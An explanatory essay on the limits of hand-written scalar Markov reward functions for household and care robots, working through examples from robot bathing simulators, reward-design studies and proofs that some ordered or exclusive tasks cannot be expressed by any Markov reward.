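# Why hand-written scalar reward functions fail to capture norms, conflicting preferences and multi-step instructions in real-world robots

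## Reward functions and how a robot learns from them

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine receives a number after each action and gradually changes how it acts to increase the total. A reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. For a robot, it is usually a short program that an engineer writes by hand, and it is the main place where the engineer states what the robot should achieve.

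Hand-written reward functions have worked well for walking, where the robot can earn reward for moving forward, and for picking up objects. They are harder to write for a robot that bathes people or cleans their homes, because the people around it expect ordinary manners, have conflicting wishes, and give instructions whose steps must be followed in order. A hand-written function that returns one number at a time misses much of this. Many of these failures are mistakes in writing the function, but some follow from the mathematics of reward, and more careful writing would not prevent them.

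### A robot that collects cups

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a robot that gathers empty cans in an office. Here, the robot collects dirty cups in a flat instead. Its *state*, the information about the world on which its reward and decisions depend at a given moment, is only its battery level, full or low. Its *actions* are to search for cups, to wait until someone brings one or, when the battery is low, to recharge. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for a given current state and action. The figures below are illustrative.

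| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | search | full | 0.8 | 2 |
| full | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | dies; someone carries the robot to its charger; full | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | recharge | full | 1 | 0 |
| either | wait | unchanged | 1 | 0.5 |

Each cup adds 1 to the reward. A search normally brings in two cups, and waiting brings in half a cup on average. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "search when full, recharge when low".

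To compare policies, one adds up the rewards over time, usually counting later ones for less. The sum is the *return*:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first action, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and the discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*.

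Take γ = 0.9, and suppose the first search brings in two cups and leaves the battery low. A robot that now recharges and then searches again collects 2, 0 and 2:

G = 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.62

If the robot searches anyway, there is a 40% chance that the battery runs out on the second step. Someone then carries the robot to its charger, and the third search succeeds, for a return of 2 − 2.7 + 1.62 = 0.92. There is a 60% chance that the second search brings in two more cups. The third step then has the same odds, so its average reward is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, and the return averages 2 + 1.8 + 0 = 3.8. The *expected return* is the average of these outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 3.8, or about 2.65, which is less than the robot would get by recharging.

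Recharging is still the better policy if the robot runs forever. Starting from a full battery, the policy that recharges has an expected return of about 16.9, compared with about 14.4 for the policy that always searches. But this depends heavily on the rescue penalty of −3. If the engineer had set the size of that penalty below roughly 0.7, the best policy would be never to recharge. The robot would repeatedly run its battery flat, and whoever was at home would have to carry it each time.

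The discount factor, γ, also sets how far ahead the calculation reaches. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) repeats a rule of thumb that about 1/(1 − γ) steps count, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, a hundred steps is ten seconds, much less time than a bath takes.

In practice the robot starts without the table and has to learn by acting. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, keeps an estimate of the return for every pair of state and action. After each step it moves one estimate a little towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. Suppose the estimate for "search when low" is 14, the battery dies, and the best estimate for a full battery is 15. The target is −3 + 0.9 × 15 = 10.5, and with a step size of 0.1 the estimate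 falls from 14 to 13.65. If the robot keeps trying every action in every state, the estimates approach the true values, and the robot can then pick the action with the highest estimate. Robots with real joints and cameras have far too many states for a table, so engineers use neural networks instead. In either case the goal affects the estimates only through the reward, so anything the engineer wanted but didn't program into the reward has no effect on them.

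### What "Markov" and "scalar" rule out

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The cup robot's state meets this requirement for the battery. But suppose the parents want the robot to enter the nursery at most once an evening. Even if the state also includes the robot's current room, it doesn't record past visits, so the program must score the second visit the same as the first. The engineer can add a visit counter so that the reward can depend on it. But somebody has to think of adding it, and accurate predictions of the robot's movements don't reveal that it is missing.

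"Scalar" means that the reward is a single number. States and actions can be long lists of readings and motor commands, but the reward cannot be a list of separate scores, so everything that matters has to go on one scale. In the table above, one rescue counts as much as three cups, whether or not anybody in the flat would agree. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, observe that reward functions work best when every outcome has a value in some common unit such as time, money or energy. They give counterexamples from housework, where it is hard to put a meaningful value on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. A single number also forces a comparison between any two outcomes, because either one scores higher or they tie.

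### Two jobs for one number

Engineers use a reward both to define the task and to guide learning. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, illustrates the difference with chess. A reward for winning defines the task exactly, but it arrives only once per game, and a program learns slowly from so little feedback. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen arrives more often, even though capturing the queen is not itself the goal. An extra reward for signs of progress is called a *shaping reward*.

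Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them even if that means losing the game. They say the reward should convey what the designer wants done, not how to do it. Hints about method belong elsewhere, such as in the robot's initial policy.

This advice is good but often hard to follow. In *Hyperagents* (2026), for example, the test task is to write a reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot to get its torso as high as possible. Torso height defines the task exactly, but it works poorly as a training reward because a jump begins with a crouch, which lowers the torso. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which reports experiments with simulated human arms, found that a guiding term such as distance to the target was crucial for training, and that high success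 rates also required a bonus for finishing. The experiments also included a penalty for effort. With one measure of effort, weighting this penalty too heavily produced an arm that did not move at all.

Some engineers leave out the guidance, and *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent robotics projects that reward only success. But the conventional hand-written reward both guides the robot and defines the task. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe such a reward for putting a bowl on a plate. The program uses the distance to the target to guide the robot and defines success as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open.

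Longer reward programs combine more terms. The formula in *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a success bonus, a shaping reward and increments for task-specific events, then subtracts penalties for large actions, joint movement, collisions and elapsed time. Nearly every term has its own *weight*, a number that the engineer tunes. A learning algorithm that receives only the total cannot separate the goal from the hints. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that every term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign or a badly chosen scale can yield a high return without task success. It recommends measuring success separately from the return. More generally, Roy writes that a reward has to let the robot learn efficiently and also lead to the behaviour its designers intend, and that these aims often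 conflict.

### The reward hypothesis

All this rests on the *reward hypothesis*, the claim that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. Sutton and Barto concede that this might look limiting at first, but reply that it has proved flexible and widely applicable in practice.

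Researchers dispute the reward hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the assumptions that have shaped their field. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) show that, under their interpretation of its terms, it holds for Markov rewards exactly when a person's preferences satisfy five conditions. One condition is that the person can rank any two outcomes or call them equal. This seems to me to settle less than the title suggests, since it leaves open whether the things people want from a robot meet the five conditions.

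Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, an engineer may not be able to find it and write it down.

### Preferences, norms and instructions

A *preference* is a ranking of one outcome above another. An old man may prefer a slow wash with pauses to a quick one, while his daughter, who has to leave for work, prefers the quick one.

A *norm* is a rule of conduct that people expect others to follow, often with exceptions and with duties that arise after a breach. For example, a care robot should knock before it opens the bathroom door, but if it hears someone fall, it should go straight in. If it walks in on someone by mistake, it should leave and apologise.

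A *multi-step instruction* is one whose fulfilment depends on the order or history of events, such as "change the sheets, then help her back into bed". The final scene, a woman lying in a made bed, looks much the same whether or not the robot changed the sheets first. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), a paper on turning everyday language into robot actions, describes reward functions as a brittle way to specify an exact sequence, because each sequence, such as three steps up and then two down, would need its own reward function.

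Instructions of this sort are hard to express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and conflicting preferences are hard to reduce to a single number. Norms can present both problems, since the duty to apologise depends on what has already happened and it is not obvious that the duty to knock should be traded against speed.

### Inexpressible tasks and badly written rewards

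Some reward functions fail because the designer missed a better one that was available. Suppose the cup robot keeps running its battery flat because the engineer set the rescue penalty at 0.5. The engineer can easily fix this with a larger penalty over the same two states. In a similar exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot gets 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it never gets better at escaping. Every escape earns a total of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. A reward of −1 for each step in the maze would make faster escapes earn more. Sorg imagines a self-driving car that earns reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing. It drives on the shoulder because its designer forgot to account for the shoulder in the reward.

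For other tasks, no better reward exists. In the simplest version of the definition that Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a reward expresses a task when every acceptable policy has the highest possible expected return and every other policy has a lower one. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. A kitchen equivalent might be a robot that may mop north, south, east or west but must keep to one direction to avoid crossed streaks. Each of the four policies is easy to carry out, but no Markov reward gives exactly those four the highest expected return, because it scores each stroke separately, regardless of whether the stroke matches the others. The engineer could reward only northward strokes, but that would rule out three equally acceptable ways to mop.

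The bed example is different. If the state leaves out whether the sheets are fresh, neither the reward nor the policy can depend on it, so no choice of reward values will help. Adding one entry to the state, "sheets changed since she got up", lets the reward express the instruction. Littman and colleagues describe a navigation problem in which no size of penalty for hitting obstacles produces the behaviour they want, but they can get that behaviour by also recording whether the robot has already hit something.

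So whether a reward can express a task depends on how the world is described, and a richer description can make an inexpressible task expressible. The most thorough fix would be to put the entire history into the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards over arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning. Their algorithm takes a task and a finite environment and returns a reward that expresses the task, or reports that none exists. It needs the full list of states and transition probabilities, which an engineer has for the cup robot but not for a real home.

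## A hand-written reward for washing a person in bed, and how such rewards are tuned

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free simulator in which robot arms learn six kinds of care: scratching an itch, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, lifting an arm and bathing. In the bathing task, which has a hand-written reward, a simulated person lies on a bed while the robot uses a washcloth tool to wipe off markers spaced 3 cm apart all around the person's right arm. A trial lasts 20 seconds, and the robot chooses a movement ten times a second.

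### The terms of the reward

The reward adds a task part and a preference part. Civit Bertran (2020), in *Reinforcement learning for robotic assisted tasks*, trained one of the simulator's robots to bathe and sets out the formula. With simpler symbols, the task part is:

task reward = −a × distance − b × movement + w × new markers

Here a, b and w are weights. "Distance" is the shortest gap between the cloth and the person. The penalty on distance is a shaping reward that draws the robot towards the body before it has wiped anything. "Movement" is the total size of the joint movements the robot commands. The robot earns w for each marker the cloth touches for the first time.

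The preference part subtracts penalties for things a person would probably dislike. Erickson and colleagues use the same seven weights for all their tasks and switch off the penalties a task doesn't need. Civit Bertran's formula for bathing includes three of these penalties.

| What the penalty measures | Weight | Used for bathing |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 | yes |
| Force on the person away from the place that needs help | 0.01 | yes |
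| Force above 10 newtons at that place | 0.05 | yes |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 | no |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 | no |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 | no |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 | no |

A newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. None of the penalties covers the water's temperature, how much of the person's body is bare, or whether the person has asked the robot to stop.

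The simulator makes such terms easy to write. Assistive Gym's programming guide, *Creating a New Assistive Environment* (2021), builds a small task in which the robot reaches towards a person's mouth. The reward is a distance multiplied by a weight from a settings file, plus a preference score. The program calculates the force on the person by adding up the contact forces from the physics engine. A robot in a real bedroom has to estimate those forces from its sensors. Force and speed are easy to measure in a simulator, which may partly explain why these rewards include them but not embarrassment.

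### What one marker is worth

Because everything ends up in one sum, the weights fix how much force the robot should be willing to apply for one more marker. Civit Bertran describes the high-force penalty as zero up to 10 newtons and proportional to the whole force beyond that. Pressing with F newtons for one step, a tenth of a second, therefore costs 0.05 × F. A new marker pays w, so it outweighs

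w / 0.05 = 20w newtons

for one step. If w is 1, one marker makes up for a 20-newton press. If w is 5, it makes up for 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack. Pressing for longer costs more: a full second at 20 newtons uses up ten markers' worth of reward when w is 1.

The other weights also imply trade-offs, and some are odd. The robot loses 1 per step for pressing the cloth on the person's arm with 20 newtons, but only 0.2 for resting its elbow on their ribs with the same force. Below the force limit the order reverses, because a steady 9-newton press with the cloth carries no penalty while even a light touch from the elbow does. The printed formula for the speed penalty adds the speeds of the left and right hands and, for a robot with one arm, counts the same hand twice. A one-armed robot moving at 20 cm a second therefore loses 0.1 per step, or 20 over a whole trial.

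Erickson and colleagues offer these numbers as a baseline for other researchers to change. But a robot is trained on them as if they were exact, and nothing in the reward indicates that the designer cared a great deal about the 10-newton limit and hardly at all about the difference between 0.01 and 0.02.

### What the robots learned

The original experiments are several years old, and a later simulator runs the same kind of training far faster, but the results are still informative about the reward. With a person who tried to hold still, the robot with the highest average return was Sawyer, a commercial arm, which succeeded in 24% of 100 trials. When the person could move and cooperate, the best was another arm, Jaco, at 81%. Because these are different robots, the gap of 57 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation. However, average returns rose with cooperation for all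 four robots tested, from 104 to 194 for Jaco.

Erickson and colleagues made the simulated person cooperative by training it alongside the robot on the same reward, so the person learned to move in whatever way earned the robot more reward. Civit Bertran reports that, with the Sawyer robot, the person rests until the robot has cleaned the upper side of the arm, then moves towards the robot and turns the forearm about 180 degrees. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (2022) reports something similar in a modified bathing task, where a robot that merely keeps its tool on the forearm can be good enough if the person turns the forearm. The reward has no penalty for the person's exertion, which would matter a good deal for someone weak after a stroke, and the 81% is weak evidence of how such a person would fare.

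In Civit Bertran's run with the cooperating person, the force peaked at about 20 newtons, twice the limit. By the formula above, that peak subtracts about 1 point from the reward in a single step. Sawyer's average return was 57 points higher in the cooperative setting than with a still person, so a few hard presses barely change the total.

With a still person, the robot in Civit Bertran's experiment moved smoothly and gently, but it kept stroking the same part of the arm until time ran out. This was probably partly because the robot couldn't tell which parts it had already wiped. The simulator records which markers the cloth has touched, because it rewards each only once, but the robot doesn't receive that record. Its inputs are the position of its tool, its joint angles, the forces at the tool and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist, and its policy has no memory of earlier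 steps. If the cloth returns to the same place with everything else unchanged, the robot has no basis for choosing differently now that the skin there is clean. The distance term doesn't help, since it is as small on clean skin as on dirty skin.

### Success at 30%

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), a robot succeeds at bathing if it wipes off at least 30% of the markers, so it can leave 70% of them on the arm and still pass. By that threshold, the 24% success rate means that in about three out of four trials Sawyer wiped off less than 30% of the markers on one arm.

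A low threshold for success is defensible when comparing learning algorithms on a hard task with a 20-second limit. It would be an inappropriate standard for a nurse, which readers may forget when they see a result reported as a "success".

The same paper also tested the trained robots with real people in virtual reality. Eight able-bodied volunteers aged 19 to 24 wore headsets and lay on a real hospital bed while a simulated robot tried to wash their simulated arm. Two robots, Jaco and a larger machine called the PR2, had succeeded in 28% and 13% of bathing trials with simulated people, but both scored 0% with the volunteers. The PR2 sometimes moved away from the person. The volunteers rated whether the robot had successfully helped on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), and the average for bathing was 1.2.

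Erickson and colleagues traced the failures mainly to the simulated bodies, which had two fixed heights and did not bend at the waist. They varied torso height and waist angles and retrained the policies. The volunteers found the new policies clearly better across the four tasks. In bathing, average returns rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for Jaco, but success stayed at 0%.

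The old and new policies had earned similar returns on simulated people. A designer tuning the reward from those returns alone would have seen no reason to prefer the new policies, and might have spent weeks adjusting the reward's weights even though the problem was the mannequin's height.

Arm lifting failed differently. The robot had to scoop up an arm that hung off the bed and lay it beside the person's body. The trained robots often lifted with the thin edge of the tool, which pressed hard on the skin. This time the reward did include a penalty for pressure, and the robots received large negative returns, averaging between −162 and −228. They still lifted this way because training had not found a better method, and the best of them succeeded in only 8% of trials. Adding a penalty to a reward doesn't ensure that the robot will learn to avoid what it penalizes.

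### What a bath involves

Real bathing robots existed before this simulator. *Towards an Assistive Robot that Autonomously Performs Bed Baths for Patient Hygiene* (King, Chen and colleagues, 2010) describes one that wiped debris off human skin. An operator picked the area with a laser pointer interface, and the robot wiped it by itself. The marker task resembles that job fairly well, but it resembles a bath much less.

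In 2024, Madan, Valdez and colleagues described RABBIT, a robot system that washes, rinses and dries a person. It uses an ordinary camera and a thermal camera to tell dry, soapy and wet skin apart, and it wipes with a soft tool, using motions modelled on those of professional carers. Twelve people tried it, including one with severe mobility limitations. The engineers programmed the motions directly, so RABBIT needs no reward to make it rinse after washing. More recently, researchers have used motion capture and touch sensors to record carers as they bathe someone, with the aim of transferring their skill to robots.

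Compared with RABBIT, the simulator's reward treats washing an arm much like dusting a shelf. It counts markers, which are either present or gone, so it would give full credit for soaping the arm, even though unrinsed soap arguably leaves the skin worse than before. An engineer could add soap and water to the state and write reward terms for them, but would also have to encode the order of the steps.

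The reward also needs terms for modesty. *Bodies Uncovered* (2021) trains a robot to pull back a blanket and expose only the part of the body that needs care. Its reward subtracts up to 100 points for exposing other parts, in proportion to how much is exposed, and up to 200 for covering the head. It also subtracts 150 if the robot lets go of the blanket 1.5 metres or more from where it took hold. This last penalty is meant to stop the robot pulling the blanket from one corner of the bed to the opposite one. But when the terms are added together, the robot loses more points for dragging the blanket that far than for exposing all the rest of the body, which probably nobody intended.

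### Preferences as ranges in Assistax

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt several of these tasks to run on graphics processors. The bathing task has 52 target points on one arm. The robot earns a reward for being close to the nearest unvisited point, and a bonus for each new point it visits. This partly fixes the repeated stroking, because the robot's inputs also include the distance to the next unvisited point, which guides it there.

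The preferences have a different form from those in Assistive Gym. A person has a preferred range for force, by default 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, and one for speed, by default 6 to 14 cm a second. Inside the range the robot gets full marks. Outside it, the score is

exp(−(x − c)² / 2h²)

where x is the actual force or speed, c is the middle of the range and h is half its width. For the default force range, c is 2.5 and h is 1.

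| Force in newtons | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 to 3.5 | 1 |
| 3.6 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.04 |
| 20 | practically 0 |
| 80 | practically 0 |

Unlike a plain penalty, a range accounts for washing that is too weak as well as too rough. But the score falls abruptly at the edge of the range, where a change of a tenth of a newton can lower it from 1 to about 0.6. No contact at all scores the same as 5 newtons. Forces well above the range also score alike, so 80 newtons is treated no worse than 20. Under the older reward, the penalty for 80 newtons is four times the penalty for 20. For a fragile person the older form seems safer here, even though its weights look cruder.

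Assistax also penalises new touches, to discourage poking. It counts a new touch whenever the force rises from below 0.1 newtons to above it in one step, so the program has to remember the previous step. The rule could also penalise a robot that lifts the sponge for a good reason, such as to reach the underside of the arm.

The designers then reserve 40% to 50% of the highest reward available per step for preferences and divide it in proportion to the weights. Suppose that only force and speed matter and that their weights are equal, so each gets half of the reserved amount. If the person comes to care three times as much about force, force gets three-quarters and speed gets one-quarter. If the person instead starts to mind both twice as much, perhaps because of a painful rash, the division and the reward stay the same. A separate factor scales all the preferences together, but someone has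 to know to increase it.

In Assistax, the robot receives the ranges and weights that describe a person's preferences as inputs, but real patients don't provide this information. To test how robots perform with unfamiliar people, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained them with 5 simulated partners, chosen because they cared most about speed, and tested them with 625 others. Performance fell markedly, and almost all of the fall came from the preference part of the reward. The choice of partners made the test deliberately hard, and the gap shrank a great deal when training covered more people or a more typical sample. Still, a designer who tunes weights for one imagined patient is in a worse position than a robot trained with five partners.

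*Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance* (Qin, Ban and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the robot knows only the task reward. The simulated person also cares about spills, stray contact and excessive force, with weights that vary between people. The robot has to estimate those weights from the interaction.

### Train, watch, adjust, repeat

The designer usually guesses some weights, trains a robot, watches what it does, changes whatever seems to be at fault and trains again.

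A designer tuning the reward has to work from results like those of Civit Bertran's second experiment, in which the person's arm was slightly bent instead of straight. After about 60 hours of training, the robot cleaned part of the arm but missed the upper part and some of the underside, and it sometimes trembled.

| | Straight arm | Bent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean force (newtons) | 2.26 | 2.09 |
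| Highest force (newtons) | 4.10 | 16.29 |
| Mean speed (cm per second) | 19.46 | 12.86 |
| Return | 126.47 | 87.07 |

A designer can tell from the lower return that something is worse, but not what. The 16-newton peak is the most worrying entry in the table, yet a single step at that force lowers the return by only about 0.8 points. Most of the 39-point shortfall must have come from elsewhere, such as the unwiped markers. Civit Bertran recommends more training. Another designer might have raised the force penalty, and a third might have suspected the simulated elbow, and there is no way to tell from these numbers which of them would be right.

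Raising a penalty can also backfire, because changing one term changes the relative weight of all the others. Suppose w is 5 and a clumsy robot, early in training, wipes one marker every five steps while pressing with 15 newtons. It gets 1 per step from markers and loses 0.75 to the force penalty, so touching the person increases its total reward. If the designer doubles the penalty to make the robot gentler, the loss becomes 1.5 per step. Touching the person now reduces the total, and the robot may learn to keep away from the arm before it learns a light touch. If the designer then adds a bonus for contact, the robot may learn to rest the cloth on the arm without moving it.

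There are too many possible settings to try them all. A reward for wiping a table, from *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), has seven adjustable weights and an overall scale. Trying five values for each would give 390,625 combinations. Training a bathing robot takes about 19 minutes in Assistax, compared with hours in the older simulator, but at 19 minutes each, that many combinations would still take 14 years on one machine. People therefore try a few settings that look promising, or use a program to search for good ones.

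### How well designers do

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this routine in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In their survey, 92% of the reinforcement learning practitioners who answered said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards had been suboptimal and led to unintended behaviour.

The researchers also watched experts design rewards for a small puzzle called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it should spend as much time as possible not hungry. The expert chooses a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, trains the agent, looks at the result and revises the rewards.

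Many experts ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. Even a correct ranking can leave the agent hungry, because the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, while the experts judged one moment at a time. Suppose the reward is 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for the rest. An agent that stays beside the water collects close to 0.5 at every step. One that walks back and forth to eat is thirsty for part of each trip and may average less.

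Booth and colleagues also found, both in computer experiments and among the experts, that a reward tuned with one learning algorithm can work badly with another, or with the same algorithm under different settings. The weights that come out of trial and error partly reflect the software that the designer happened to use. For a bathing robot, a routine software upgrade could undo months of tuning, even though the patient and the task are unchanged.

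*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), by Knox, Allievi and colleagues, reviews published rewards for self-driving cars and proposes eight simple checks. One is to calculate the break-even crash rate, at which a car scores the same for driving as for staying parked. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 for a crash and gets nothing for standing still, it breaks even at one crash every 100 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often scores more by driving than by staying parked. Among the published rewards that the researchers could test this way, even the lowest break-even rate was about 2,000 times their estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

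Probably none of those designers would have accepted such a crash rate if asked. They chose weights that made training work, and nobody calculated the crash rate those weights made acceptable. The calculation is worth doing because it takes only a few minutes. The figure of 20w newtons per marker above comes from the same check, applied to the bathing reward.

*Learning a High-quality Robotic Wiping Policy*, a later paper on robot wiping, describes a fault that no choice of weight fixes. The robot must wipe a surface with steady pressure and also finish the job. With the obvious reward, it either rushed to finish or kept wiping to collect more reward for quality. A simplified calculation shows why. Let good wiping earn q per step and finishing earn a bonus B. Delaying the finish by one step gains q and loses (1 − γ)B, because the bonus shrinks by the discount factor γ. With q = 1 and γ =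 0.99, the gain and loss are equal when B is 100. The robot earns most by never finishing if the bonus is smaller, and by finishing at once if it is larger. The researchers instead changed the form of the reward by bounding it, and had a language model adjust the weights during training. In simulation, the robot then reached its goal in 98% of runs.

The published Assistax formulas contain a similar incentive. A robot that holds its sponge 6 cm from the last unvisited point receives about 0.96 per step for being close. Touching the point adds a bonus of 3 but ends the trial. Within about five steps, hovering yields more total reward than finishing the wash. A learning algorithm may never discover this strategy, but it would get a higher return if it did.

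## Instructions with several steps

Neither bathing reward has a term for the order of the work. Many household instructions are mostly about order, such as "Vacuum, then mop, and stay off the floor until it is dry."

### Two histories with the same ending

The robot waits in the hall beside the kitchen. Its state records only whether the kitchen floor is wet or dry, and the floor starts dry. When the robot vacuums, it drives in, cleans and returns to the hall, and the floor stays dry. When it mops, it works its way back to the door and leaves the floor wet. When it waits, a wet floor dries.

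The last part of the instruction gives no trouble here. The state records wetness, so the engineer can subtract points whenever the robot drives onto a wet floor. The trouble is with "vacuum, then mop". Compare two histories:

- vacuum, mop, wait
- mop, wait, vacuum

A robot told to vacuum the kitchen and then mop it could vacuum, mop and wait for the floor to dry, or it could mop, wait and then vacuum. Both histories end with the robot in the hall and a dry floor, but only the first follows the instruction. In the second, the robot pushes wet dust around the kitchen. Both consist of the same three steps: vacuuming a dry floor, mopping a dry floor, and waiting beside a wet one. A Markov reward gives each step a fixed number, say v, m and w, so without discounting both histories total v + m + w, whatever numbers the engineer picks.

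Discounting breaks the tie, but it doesn't help. The returns are now:

| History | Return |
|---|---|
| vacuum, mop, wait | v + γm + γ²w |
| mop, wait, vacuum | m + γw + γ²v |
| vacuum, vacuum, vacuum | v + γv + γ²v |

The right order beats the wrong one only if (1 + γ)v is greater than m + γw, and under the same condition, vacuuming three times beats the right order. With γ = 0.9, v = 2, m = 3 and w = 0, for example, the right order earns 4.7 and the wrong one 4.62, but a robot that only vacuums earns 5.42. The state records only whether the floor is dry, which it is both before and after the first vacuuming, so if vacuuming is better than mopping the first time, it is also better the second time.

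### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues prove that failures like this can occur whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length, as in the cleaning example. In each case, there is some task in some environment for which no Markov reward works.

Their proof uses a task with the logical form "one or the other, but not both", known as exclusive or, or XOR. A household version has a robot that cleans the kitchen, then the bathroom, then the kitchen again, and so on. In each room it uses a red or a blue cloth. Either colour will do, but for hygiene the two rooms must not share one. Let the reward for the red cloth be a in the kitchen and c in the bathroom, and for the blue cloth b in the kitchen and d in the bathroom. Up to a common factor, the returns are:

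| Kitchen | Bathroom | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + γd |
| blue | red | yes | b + γc |
| red | red | no | a + γc |
| blue | blue | no | b + γd |

Red-then-blue has to beat red-then-red, so d must be greater than c. But blue-then-red also has to beat blue-then-blue, so c must be greater than d, which is a contradiction. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not remove the contradiction.

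The same reasoning applies to a robot that may mop in any direction as long as it keeps to one. If a reward makes both "always north" and "always east" optimal policies from every square of the floor, then north and east are both optimal moves in every square. A robot that goes north in some squares and east in others still makes an optimal move each time, so it earns as much reward as one that keeps to a single direction, but it leaves the crossed streaks the owner wanted to avoid.

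How much this matters depends partly on how strictly one reads "express". Suppose that, because of the fumes, the robot may use bleach in the kitchen, in the bathroom or in neither, but not in both. No Markov reward gives the three acceptable policies equal returns and a lower return to using bleach in both rooms. But a small penalty for bleach in each room ranks all three above using it in both, and few owners would insist on an exact tie. No Markov reward expresses the cloth task, even under this looser reading. Another of the counterexamples is harmless because it requires a particular action in a state that the robot never reaches.

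Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. But people don't choose household tasks at random, so we can't infer from the experiment what share of real instructions would fail.

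### Finding a reward when one exists

For a small environment with known probabilities, a computer can answer the question with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Abel and colleagues' method for a set of acceptable policies works as follows.

1. For each policy, compute the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, counting later times for less. The return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
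2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Require every acceptable policy to beat these by some margin.
4. Find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If it is above zero, those rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

The fringe is enough because one can improve any bad policy by changing its action in one state at a time until it is a best policy. These changes must take it across the fringe, so policies that beat the fringe also beat everything beyond it. This greatly reduces the number of policies to consider. With 20 states and three actions there are about 3.5 billion policies, but a single acceptable policy has only 40 neighbours.

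In the cloth task with γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 5.26 for the kitchen and 4.74 for the bathroom. Two of the conditions require 4.74(d − c) and 4.74(c − d) each to be at least the margin. Adding them shows that the margin is at most zero, so the program reports that no reward exists. If the owner settles for red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom, a reward of 1 for each of those choices and 0 for the others works, with a margin of 4.74.

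Abel and colleagues also tried a reward designed this way on a small grid with a fire in one square. Q-learning quickly found one of two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour. A reward designed for one home may not work in another, because sometimes no single reward expresses a task in every home, even when each home has a reward that does.

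### Adding the history to the state

As with the bed sheets, one solution is to add the missing information to the state. The cleaning robot's state needs an entry for whether it has vacuumed since the last mopping, and the cloth robot's state needs one for the colour used in the last room. Ordinary Markov rewards can then express both tasks.

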